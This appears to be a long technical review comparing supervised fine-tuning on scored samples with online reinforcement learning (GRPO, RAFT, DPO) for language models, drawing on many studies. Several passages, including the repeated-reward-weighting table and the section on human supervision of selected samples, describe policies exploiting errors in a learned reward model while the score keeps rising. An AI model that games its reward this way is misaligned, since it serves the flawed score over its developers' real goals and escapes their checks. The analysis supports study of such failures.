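The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, learned rewards stopped helping earlier and could start to do harm. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward, though over only a handful of reward models. High variance isn't enough without accuracy. In a further test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance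 produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best true reward.

Compressed scores don't cause this problem for every method. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the ranking. SFT on the best output per prompt can use the same ranking. Among online methods, GRPO cancels a uniform compression when it divides by the standard deviation. But if every answer in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no differences to enlarge. This happens often with a 0-or-1 verifier, because the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The variance is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.001 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

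*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found prompts that SFT could improve but RL hardly could. In the one-logit policy, with a reward of 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p, the probability of the correct output, and its slope with respect to that output's logit is p(1 − p). SFT on the correct output maximises log p, whose slope is 1 − p. At p = 0.001, the SFT slope is about 1,000 times as steep. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that RL needs time at least on the order of 1/σ², where σ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while SFT needs only on the order of log(1/σ).

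Three of the seven text-generation datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low and had almost no spread. In two of them, the task was to answer questions about a passage or describe a table in a sentence, and the pretrained model often just continued the text. RL had little effect on the rewards for these prompts, while SFT on the reference answers improved them. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs did not help RL.

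To test whether RL was slow because it never sampled a good answer, the researchers used small classification tasks where they could compute the expected gradient exactly, so that nothing depended on luck in sampling. They first trained each network to divide its probability among several labels, and then made a different label the correct one for some examples. RL still made very slow progress on those examples, while SFT learned them quickly.

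In all these experiments, SFT was given the correct answer from the dataset, whereas scored-data SFT has to find it among the model's own samples. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 5 of the 100 problems had no correct answer among 192 attempts, so scored-data SFT could learn nothing from them directly. The result therefore supports a short phase of training on demonstrations before RL. For one dataset, Razin and colleagues used demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual SFT steps, and RL then reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

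### Whether RL mainly selects useful prompts

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL-trained models do better on unfamiliar data mainly because GRPO filters out problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If so, a developer could filter prompts the same way for SFT and avoid most of the computation RL requires.

They tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on naming objects and locating them in pictures. A problem counted as easy if the model got it right eight times out of eight, hard if it never did, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equally large sets of each kind. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at naming objects was:

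| Further training | Photographs like the training set | Drawings and other artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Easy examples | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| Medium examples | 85.5% | 58.7% |
| Hard examples | 85.3% | 43.3% |

Training on hard examples improved results on familiar photographs but made them much worse on artistic images. Hard examples also produced larger gradients, so a few of them could dominate training. When Lu and colleagues removed only these examples from the full dataset, SFT averaged 62.1% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for ordinary SFT. It was also three to five times as fast as GRPO. For the smaller model, however, GRPO remained ahead on both unfamiliar tests of locating objects.

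Chaudhry tested the same idea with the curated problems and predicted, before training, that they would close most of SFT's gap with GRPO. Instead, SFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set. Because the difference was small, Chaudhry concludes only that the selection did not help. GRPO did about equally well with both sets, as one would expect if it filters the problems itself.

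The two results are compatible because the SFT methods differ. Lu and colleagues trained on correct labels from the dataset, so their hard examples pushed the model towards answers it had never given in eight attempts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only correct answers the model wrote itself, which already excludes most such examples. The filter therefore had far fewer harmful examples to remove in Chaudhry's experiment. It also left the number of examples per problem uneven, so easy problems still dominated.

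The curated set is fixed and reflects only what the model could do before training, whereas GRPO's filter changes with every update. On Chaudhry's mixed problems, the share of GRPO groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end. Chaudhry's result rules out a benefit from this one-time selection in this setting, but prompt selection during training could still explain some of GRPO's lead.

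In a comparison closer to scored-data SFT, Lu and colleagues trained models on visual mathematics and science problems, including a version that learned only from its own correct solutions. This version averaged 47.6% on six benchmarks for the smaller model and 53.2% for the larger one, while GRPO averaged 48.1% and 53.1%. The two methods were almost equal, whereas the gap in Chaudhry's experiment was 8 to 11 points. The number of problems may explain the difference, since Lu and colleagues had 6,400 and Chaudhry trained SFT repeatedly on answers to at most 100. However, neither experiment varied that number while holding the task fixed.

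## Refreshing the dataset between rounds

Scored-data SFT and online RL are two ends of a range in how often the developer replaces the samples. Cook and colleagues drew their samples once. Chaudhry's repeated version of SFT drew samples three times, compared with 300 times for GRPO, and recovered about 30% of GRPO's lead.

If the developer draws and scores a new dataset after every update, reward-weighted SFT becomes REINFORCE without a baseline. The first step of reward-weighted SFT on a new dataset equals a policy gradient step because the samples come from the current model, and redrawing after every update makes every step a first step. The same holds for filtering the samples, which *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 or 0. Any remaining difference from GRPO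 lies in how the method weights its samples, especially whether it uses the low-scoring ones.

### One round of RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, repeat three steps (the name stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning):

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample K outputs for each from the current model.
2. Score the outputs and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept outputs, then return to step 1 until the reward stops rising.

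RAFT repeats its cycle of sampling, ranking and fine-tuning because a fixed dataset rarely covers enough responses to teach the best policy. The steps run separately, so RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time, like one-round SFT. Developers can subtract a KL penalty from each score before ranking, much as online RL subtracts one from the reward.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes two similar methods. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) also samples several outputs per prompt and uses their scores in the fine-tuning loss. ReST-EM does the same but fine-tunes the original base model in each round, so only the data comes from the latest policy.

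In these methods, as in online RL, the reward model scores outputs from a policy that keeps changing, and Fan and colleagues' argument depends on this. But RAFT trains only on the best of the K outputs for each prompt, so it learns nothing directly from the bad ones. RAFT can also make several updates before it samples again, so the data is slightly out of date by the last update.

### What repetition does to the target

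One round of reward weighting with unlimited data and an exact fit turns the reference model into π_ref · r, normalised. The second round starts from that distribution and multiplies by r again. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)^k}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, r(x,y')^k}$$

If one output scores twice as high as another, the ratio of their probabilities doubles each round, which multiplies it by 1,024 after ten rounds. After k rounds, each output's probability under the reference model has been weighted by r^k, where r is its score. As k grows, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring output that the reference model can produce. Because r^k = exp(k log r), the distribution after k rounds is also the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with reward log r and β = 1/k. Each further round therefore acts like weakening the KL penalty.

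The earlier example had three outputs that scored 1, 2 and 10, with the third appearing once in a thousand samples. Repeated reward weighting gives:

| Rounds | Share of the third output | Mean score | True mean if the third output is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 1.93 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 37.1% | 4.64 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 8.34 | 0.33 |
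| 5 | 96.1% | 9.68 | 0.07 |

One round of SFT is mild enough that the reward model's error does little harm, but five rounds exploit that error about as much as online RL with a weak KL penalty does.

RAFT's selection rule concentrates even faster. If no two outputs have the same score, the best of K draws from a best-of-K distribution has the same distribution as the best of K² draws from the original, so k rounds are equivalent to a single best-of-K^k. For example, four rounds of best-of-4 match one best-of-256. A verifier's binary rewards are an exception because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a power. Every output passes after the first exact round, so further rounds change nothing.

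Repetition also reduces the number of samples needed to reach a strong target. With exponential weights, k rounds at temperature β reach the same policy as one round at β/k. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, raising the average by three standard deviations in a single round left only two or three effective samples out of 20,000. Three rounds that each raise it by one standard deviation keep about 7,400 per round. To get that many in one round, the developer would have to draw about 60 million samples, compared with 60,000 across the three rounds.

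Real networks don't fit each dataset exactly, and errors from one round carry over into the next. ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, which at least keeps these errors from accumulating in the weights through repeated fine-tuning.

### Close to GRPO without the bad samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with several online methods on mathematics problems with a verifier. They used a collection of about 860,000 problems, drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round, and tuned every method. Their RAFT kept all the correct answers. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The scores are average accuracies on three benchmarks:

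| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. Chaudhry found a much larger gap, but Chaudhry's repeated SFT made nearly 2,000 updates on three sets of samples, while RAFT++ made only a handful on each set. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is at best weak evidence that stale samples do harm. The gain from RAFT to RAFT++ is better evidence, because the model, data and filter stayed the same. The correction needs clipping as well as the ratio, since the method did worse than plain RAFT with the ratio alone.

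RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 rounds, and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, had dropped quickly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help keep the model exploring. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which let rare tokens gain more probability, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved late in training.

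Dropping problems for which every sampled answer was wrong gave plain REINFORCE its largest improvement, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to the same filtering. That explanation may be incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives these problems zero gradient, yet that change alone did not raise the reward.

### Is GRPO a form of SFT?

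Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO, as developers use it on language models, reduces to filtered iterative SFT. Their argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the state is just the text so far, so each token changes it in a completely predictable way. The second is that the reward arrives at the end and counts equally for every token. Under these assumptions, writing an answer amounts to a single choice among all possible answers, with no intermediate decisions to credit separately.

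Without the KL penalty, and if the probability ratios stay within the clipping range, GRPO's objective splits into two sums, one that raises the probability of correct answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones. The simplified method gives both kinds of answer equal weight.

The conclusion depends on a broad meaning of "SFT". The method samples from the current policy and trains on wrong answers with a negative sign, while ordinary SFT on scored data does neither. The reduction is a good reason to doubt that GRPO does anything sophisticated with credit assignment, but it doesn't suggest that training on a stored dataset of correct answers would give the same result.

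Samineni and colleagues tested versions with both kinds of answer and with only one kind. The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target:

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
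| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

Using both correct and incorrect answers, the simplified method scored close to GRPO except on Countdown with the larger model, where it was 5.5 points behind. It also came within about a point of GRPO on GSM8K with two bigger models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training on correct answers alone worked best on Countdown with the smaller model but trailed GRPO by almost 18 points with the larger one.

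The experiment may also help explain why RL-trained models write longer answers. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer under both GRPO and the simplified method, but not when the model trained only on correct answers. Samineni and colleagues attribute this growth to dividing each answer's advantage by its length.

### What good and bad samples each contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of sample in the same way in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight fresh answers per problem, and measured pass@k for k up to 256 on the first model and 64 on the second.

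Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers alone improved its single-attempt accuracy but lowered its pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) below the untrained model's for k above 8. Training on wrong answers alone improved single-attempt accuracy about as much as PPO and GRPO did, and kept pass@256 at least comparable to the untrained model's. With Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers alone reached 94.0% single-attempt accuracy on the MATH test problems, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

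This is odd, because in theory the two halves are the same. The probabilities of all correct and all wrong answers to a problem add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Raising the left side and lowering the sum on the right therefore have the same gradient. With unlimited samples and one update per draw, the developer would get the same result from either half. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must come from small batches, several updates per batch, and how the algorithm averages and clips the loss.

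When batches are small, training on correct answers can make a model lose most of its different solutions to a problem it always solves. Each round raises the probability of whichever solutions were sampled. These changes cancel on average, but a solution that gains by chance appears more often in the next batch and tends to gain again, until the others have nearly disappeared. Training on wrong answers doesn't have this effect, because the problem provides no wrong answers to train on.

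Zhu and colleagues analyse the same asymmetry token by token. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model samples the first. If the answer is wrong, the update lowers the first token's logit and raises the other two, by amounts proportional to 0.24, 0.18 and 0.06. The increase is therefore split according to the probabilities the model already gave the other two tokens. If the answer is correct, the signs flip, and the update lowers the other two logits even if those tokens also lead to correct answers.

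That reliance on existing preferences probably limits the method. In Samineni and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers alone left both models at 0% accuracy on Countdown, where they had started near zero. Making one wrong answer less likely helps little if the most likely alternatives are also wrong. Low starting accuracy can't fully explain the result, though, because the smaller model also started near zero on GSM8K and learned that task well. Zhu and colleagues themselves recommend training on both right and wrong answers, with more weight on the wrong ones.

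### Where RAFT fell behind

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning-Zone Energy*, used RAFT as a baseline for a method of choosing prompts. They report that it did worse than full RL on all benchmarks and conclude that SFT cannot replace RL's exploration. Their own results support this only for the larger of two models:

| Model and method | DAPO-MATH | AMC23 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full RL | 28.1% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
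| 1.5B, RAFT | 28.1% | 57.5% | 13.3% |
| 7B, full RL | 44.8% | 70.0% | 27.8% |
| 7B, RAFT | 36.3% | 57.5% | 18.9% |

The 7B gaps are large, although the 12.5-point gap on AMC23 amounts to only five of its 40 problems. Cui and colleagues' setup differs from Xiong and colleagues' in several ways. Cui and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which may have had less variety to lose. They trained on MATH, a far smaller collection, so RAFT had to reinforce its own solutions to the same problems repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues used 1,024 problems per round, so they could run 200 rounds on less than a quarter of their collection. They also tuned RAFT, while Cui and colleagues don't report RAFT's settings or whether it included the RAFT++ corrections.

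Another result in the comparison suggests that a lack of bad samples isn't the whole explanation. Reinforce-Rej, a method from Xiong and colleagues' paper, trains on both correct and wrong answers but skips problems where the answers are all correct or all wrong. It matched GRPO in their experiments. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 42.5% on the 7B model, against 47.5% for full RL, so something in the new set-up also hurt a method that learns from wrong answers.

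### Finding with RL, consolidating with SFT

Developers don't have to choose one refresh rate for the whole of training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model from Tencent, built for robots and other agents in the physical world, whose training alternates between the two methods:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a broad mixture, including a few tens of thousands of verified reasoning examples, teaches the model the format.
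2. GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt, turns it into a better reasoner.
3. The RL-trained model writes four solutions to each of a large set of questions. The developers keep a solution if its answer passes the RL reward's check and another language model approves the reasoning, and they favour questions on which the four attempts agree. About a million examples remain.
4. A fresh copy of the pre-trained model learns from these examples and from ordinary question–answer pairs.
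5. A second round of RL trains two specialists, one on graded rewards such as distance from a target point and one on right-or-wrong rewards. The developers then merge their weights.

The developers consider RL a compute-intensive way to produce reasoning at scale, so they use it to find good solutions and SFT to extend them to many more questions. They restart from the pre-trained model because the RL policy had settled on a narrow range of outputs. The filter in step 3 can also reject a correct answer with bad reasoning. The benchmark scores are for the finished model, so they don't measure how much this SFT stage contributed.

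SFT can also supply behaviour that RL builds on. Cook and colleagues wanted their student model to ask the teacher more questions, but it seldom asked any that RL could reinforce. They replaced some of the student's incorrect dialogue turns with useful questions, written with access to the answer, and fine-tuned the student on those dialogues before starting RL.

### What each refresh costs

Cui and colleagues estimate that each token takes 2 operations per model parameter to generate, 2 to score with a reward model of the same size, and 6 to train on. For best-of-8 with outputs of equal length, generating and scoring all eight takes 32 operations per parameter for each token kept, and one training pass takes 6. Ten passes over one stored dataset therefore take 92, while ten passes with new samples each time take 380, about four times as much. In practice the gap is often wider, because generating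 text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than training does.

A larger reward model further increases the share of compute spent on sampling and scoring. Liu and colleagues used one about 14 times the size of the generator. At that ratio, scoring takes roughly 29 units of compute per token instead of 2, and sampling and scoring take up nearly 98% of the compute in a best-of-8 round. A verifier takes almost no compute to run, so frequent refreshing is much more practical when the reward is exact.

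Human supervision is harder to scale than computation. Dong and colleagues say one advantage of RAFT is that people can monitor the selected samples for signs that the model is exploiting the reward. But each refresh produces a new set to check, and the policy may have learned to exploit new errors in the reward model. A person can read a few hundred of the top-scoring outputs in each of three rounds, whereas a run like Xiong and colleagues', with 200 rounds of 4,096 answers, produces about 800,000, and people can check only a small sample of them. In the three-output example, the true mean peaked after the second round while the score kept rising, so a developer who read the outputs between rounds would have had a chance to stop there.

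## When the reward model is learned and must generalise

Policies trained online against a learned reward model usually turn out better in practice than policies trained directly on the same human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues explain why this is puzzling. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 100,000 human comparisons. The reward model can score outputs that nobody compared, but it works out those scores from the same 100,000 judgements. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a dataset can add information about what produced it. The reward model can therefore lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. New samples from the policy add none either, because no person judges them. So training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well.

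The puzzle matters for Fan and colleagues' prediction because they expect online RL to gain from a reward model's accuracy on new outputs. But it doesn't arise for developers who download a reward model trained on other people's comparisons, as Fan and colleagues did with ImageReward, because that model gives them information their own data lacks.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

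The usual way to skip the reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the solution of the KL-regularised objective, which satisfies r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Read in reverse, the equation makes any policy π the best one for the reward β log(π/π_ref), which researchers call the policy's *implicit reward*. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term β log Z is the same for both outputs of a prompt and cancels, which leaves the loss

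$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred output and halved that of the other. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. Used as a reward model, the policy therefore predicts that a labeller will pick the preferred output 67% of the time. Training needs only the stored pairs and the two models' probabilities.

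Online DPO brings the reward model back. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, at each training step the current policy writes several new responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a new pair for the DPO loss.

Most experiments on the puzzle compare online training with DPO or a similar offline method. Unlike scored-data SFT, these methods use no reward model and often train on pairs of outputs that other models wrote. An online method's advantage over DPO could therefore come from something that scored-data SFT also has.

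### Why both routes should lead to the same policy

The equivalence between RL and direct training that Swamy and colleagues prove requires that reward models and policies can express the same functions. A policy gives every output a log-probability, and a developer can use that number as a reward. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions that one gets this way. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that β is 1 and that RL has a bonus for spreading probability widely (an entropy bonus) instead of a KL penalty. The proof then has three steps:

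1. Training a reward model on the comparisons and training a policy on them directly minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they have the same solution. The best reward model r̂ equals log π̂, where π̂ is the policy that direct training produces.
2. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for r̂ is exp(r̂) divided by its sum over all outputs. Since exp(r̂) is π̂, and probabilities add up to 1, this policy is π̂ again.
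3. RL finds the available policy with the smallest KL divergence to that optimum. The policy π̂ is itself available, so RL returns it.

The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible outputs, but it assumes that both stages of training reach their exact optimum. A second version, with a reference model and a KL penalty, shows that RL and DPO give the same policy if the network can represent the best policy.

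The condition on reward models and policies is fairly close to common practice, since the reward model is often a copy of the policy's network with a different last layer.

### A gap that the theorem doesn't predict

The same researchers then tested the prediction on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same human comparisons and minimised the DPO loss with the same settings. The offline method trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online method, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model of the same size ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed the training pair.

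GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Over three training runs, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training comparisons. Both methods made the same number of updates, so more training doesn't explain the gap. Online DPO also did better on a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o and that combines the likelihood of the comparisons with the KL divergence from the reference model.

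However, to save computation, the "online" method in this experiment sampled from the starting policy only once, before training. It therefore trained on a fixed scored dataset, with a pairwise loss in place of SFT's likelihood loss. The 10 to 12 points show the benefit of having a reward model score the model's own outputs, which scored-data SFT also does. They provide little evidence about the effect of sampling throughout training.

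Swamy and colleagues also sampled from the policy that offline DPO had produced, then trained it further on the reward model's rankings of those samples. This improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did, even though the reward model had been trained on exactly the same comparisons as the policy.

### Explanations that cover part of the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations before proposing their own. One is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves, which Tang and colleagues concluded from experiments described below. Swamy and colleagues counter this with the information-theoretic argument and by noting that, given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling. This reasoning assumes unlimited computation, so it leaves open whether fresh samples help a real training run.

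Another explanation is that DPO needs comparisons with broader coverage than online methods do, because otherwise it can't keep the policy close to the reference model, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the reference model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and labellers compared only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the best ratio is 3 to 1, the policy (0.675, 0.225, 0.10) has the lowest possible loss, but so does (0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99), which almost always produces the output that nobody judged. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.12 and 2.23 nats, so an online KL penalty would clearly favour the first.

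Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole explanation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and some methods with no explicit penalty do well. They also point out that their experiment used the same regulariser for both methods. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on outputs in its pairs, and the online pairs came from the policy itself. The same loss therefore constrained the online policy more effectively.

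A third possibility is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even though they contain no new information, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the earlier fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the training set. The win rate hardly changed. The test didn't vary how fresh the samples were, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from resampling as the policy changes.

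Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many models, with a narrower set in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model now only roughly matched offline DPO. Sampling again from the DPO-trained model and ranking those samples still improved it.

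Most of the offline method's disadvantage disappeared once it also trained on the starting model's own outputs, so much of the original gap seems to have come from which model produced the outputs in the pairs. Scored-data SFT always trains on such outputs, so comparisons with ordinary DPO probably overstate what a developer would gain by moving from scored-data SFT to online RL.

The fifth explanation is closest to Fan and colleagues' argument. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argued in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods do better when the learned reward is highest on outputs outside the comparison data. Online training would help in that case only if the reward model is accurate on those outputs, or at least more accurate than a policy trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that a DPO model's implicit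 reward generalises less well to new distributions than an explicit reward model.

Swamy and colleagues confirmed this ordering but found that it already appears on comparisons from the same source as the training data. They compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO policies, and with policies trained on the pairs without a reference model. The explicit models predicted held-out human comparisons best and the DPO policies worst. The same order emerged as N grew when each type of model selected the best of N summaries from a policy. Good generalisation to new outputs may thus follow from a better fit to familiar ones, but this does not explain why two copies of one network should fit the same data differently.

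### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, for many tasks, a function that evaluates outputs well is simpler than one that produces good outputs. Computer scientists call this difference a *generation–verification gap*. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour.

A reward model that gives a couplet 2 points if its lines rhyme and 0 otherwise only has to compare two line endings. A policy that writes from left to right has to choose the first ending before the second exists, so its choice has to account for how many good continuations each option allows. For example, there might be 1,000 equally likely second endings, of which 50 rhyme with "day" and none with "orange". With an entropy bonus and β = 1, the best policy gives "day" a weight of 950 + 50e², or about 1,319, and "orange" a weight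 of 1,000, so it should choose "day" 1.32 times as often as "orange". To get this right for every word, the policy effectively needs a rhyming dictionary that includes the number of rhymes for each word.

More generally, a policy's preference for the next token must summarise the rewards of all the texts that could follow it. For the simplified objective, with r for the reward of a finished text, the required quantity is

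$$Q(\text{text so far}, \text{next token}) = \log \sum_{\text{completions}} e^{\,r(\text{finished text})}$$

DPO has to learn Q from the comparisons, while an explicit reward model only has to learn r, which RL then turns into Q. If r is simpler than Q and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will make fewer errors with the same data. RL can then limit its search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The benefit comes from interpreting the same data under a better assumption, so it doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

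In a best-of-N test, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy, and even larger ones were no better. This result fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, at least among those the policy already writes. It doesn't show that a small reward model would remain accurate through a long RL run.

They also tested two tasks where the gap should shrink. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so there was little to plan. Online DPO on top of offline DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. GPT-4o judged summaries of 6,000 posts, enough to detect a gain of the size seen on ordinary summaries. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge for this task would need to know the human summary for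 each post, and a model that knew it could copy it, so judging is no simpler than writing. Online DPO did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. On the ROUGE-L task, the learned reward model may have been inaccurate because it had no access to the human summary for a new post. In that case, Fan and colleagues' account would also predict no gain. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. Their explanation also predicts that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, but they saw no sign of this with up to about 93,000 pairs, the most they could test.

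Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, give a more extreme example of a small judge. They rewarded a language model for answers close in meaning to a human-written one, as measured by a text-comparison network with only 33 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters reached a win rate of 26.3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 21.0% after SFT on the same human answers. The two methods used different software and learning rates, and the SFT was on demonstrations, so this is weak evidence about scored data. But it shows that a scorer can be useful even when it is far too small to write the answers it scores.

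### When the reward model is the weaker part

Two newer papers limit this explanation. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the network can't represent the true reward, the best policy, or either. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and measure performance as the true reward minus the KL penalty.

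| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RL and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | RL is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy network is limited, RL optimises the true reward and finds the best policy the network allows. DPO may find a worse one, and sampling online doesn't necessarily help. If only the reward model is limited, RL optimises a flawed target that DPO never uses. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, RL did better than online DPO when the researchers weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers. Online DPO did better when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. Online DPO, as they define it, gets its labels from the true preferences, so a developer whose only source of new labels is the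 flawed reward model would not get this advantage.

Shi and colleagues also show that a reward model can need less data than DPO when the reward is simple. In a task with two-token outputs, the reward depends on only k of d possible features. The reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires a method that explicitly searches for a small set of features. This search is hard to compute at scale, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't do it. But in their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, ordinary reward models still predicted preferences better than DPO policies did when data were scarce.

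Together with Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N results, this suggests that a small reward model is good enough when the quality it judges is simple. If a small network can't represent the quality, enlarging the reward model may help more than switching between SFT and RL, because both would use the same wrong scores.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the explanation that implicit rewards are less accurate because writing is harder than judging. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly. The implicit one ranked 99.3% correctly, even though its underlying policy could not write a single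 correct route.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training. To separate right from wrong answers by a margin δ, the policy never needs to make right answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as they were at the start. With δ/β = 2, it can separate them perfectly after raising the share of correct answers from one in a million to about seven in a million.

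The experiment counters the version of the argument in which a policy must learn to write well before it can judge well. It doesn't contradict the idea that training a judge first can produce a better writer. If anything, it shows that a policy's accuracy on pairs reveals little about what it writes. Online RL wouldn't have solved this task either, because the policy would never have sampled a correct route to reinforce.

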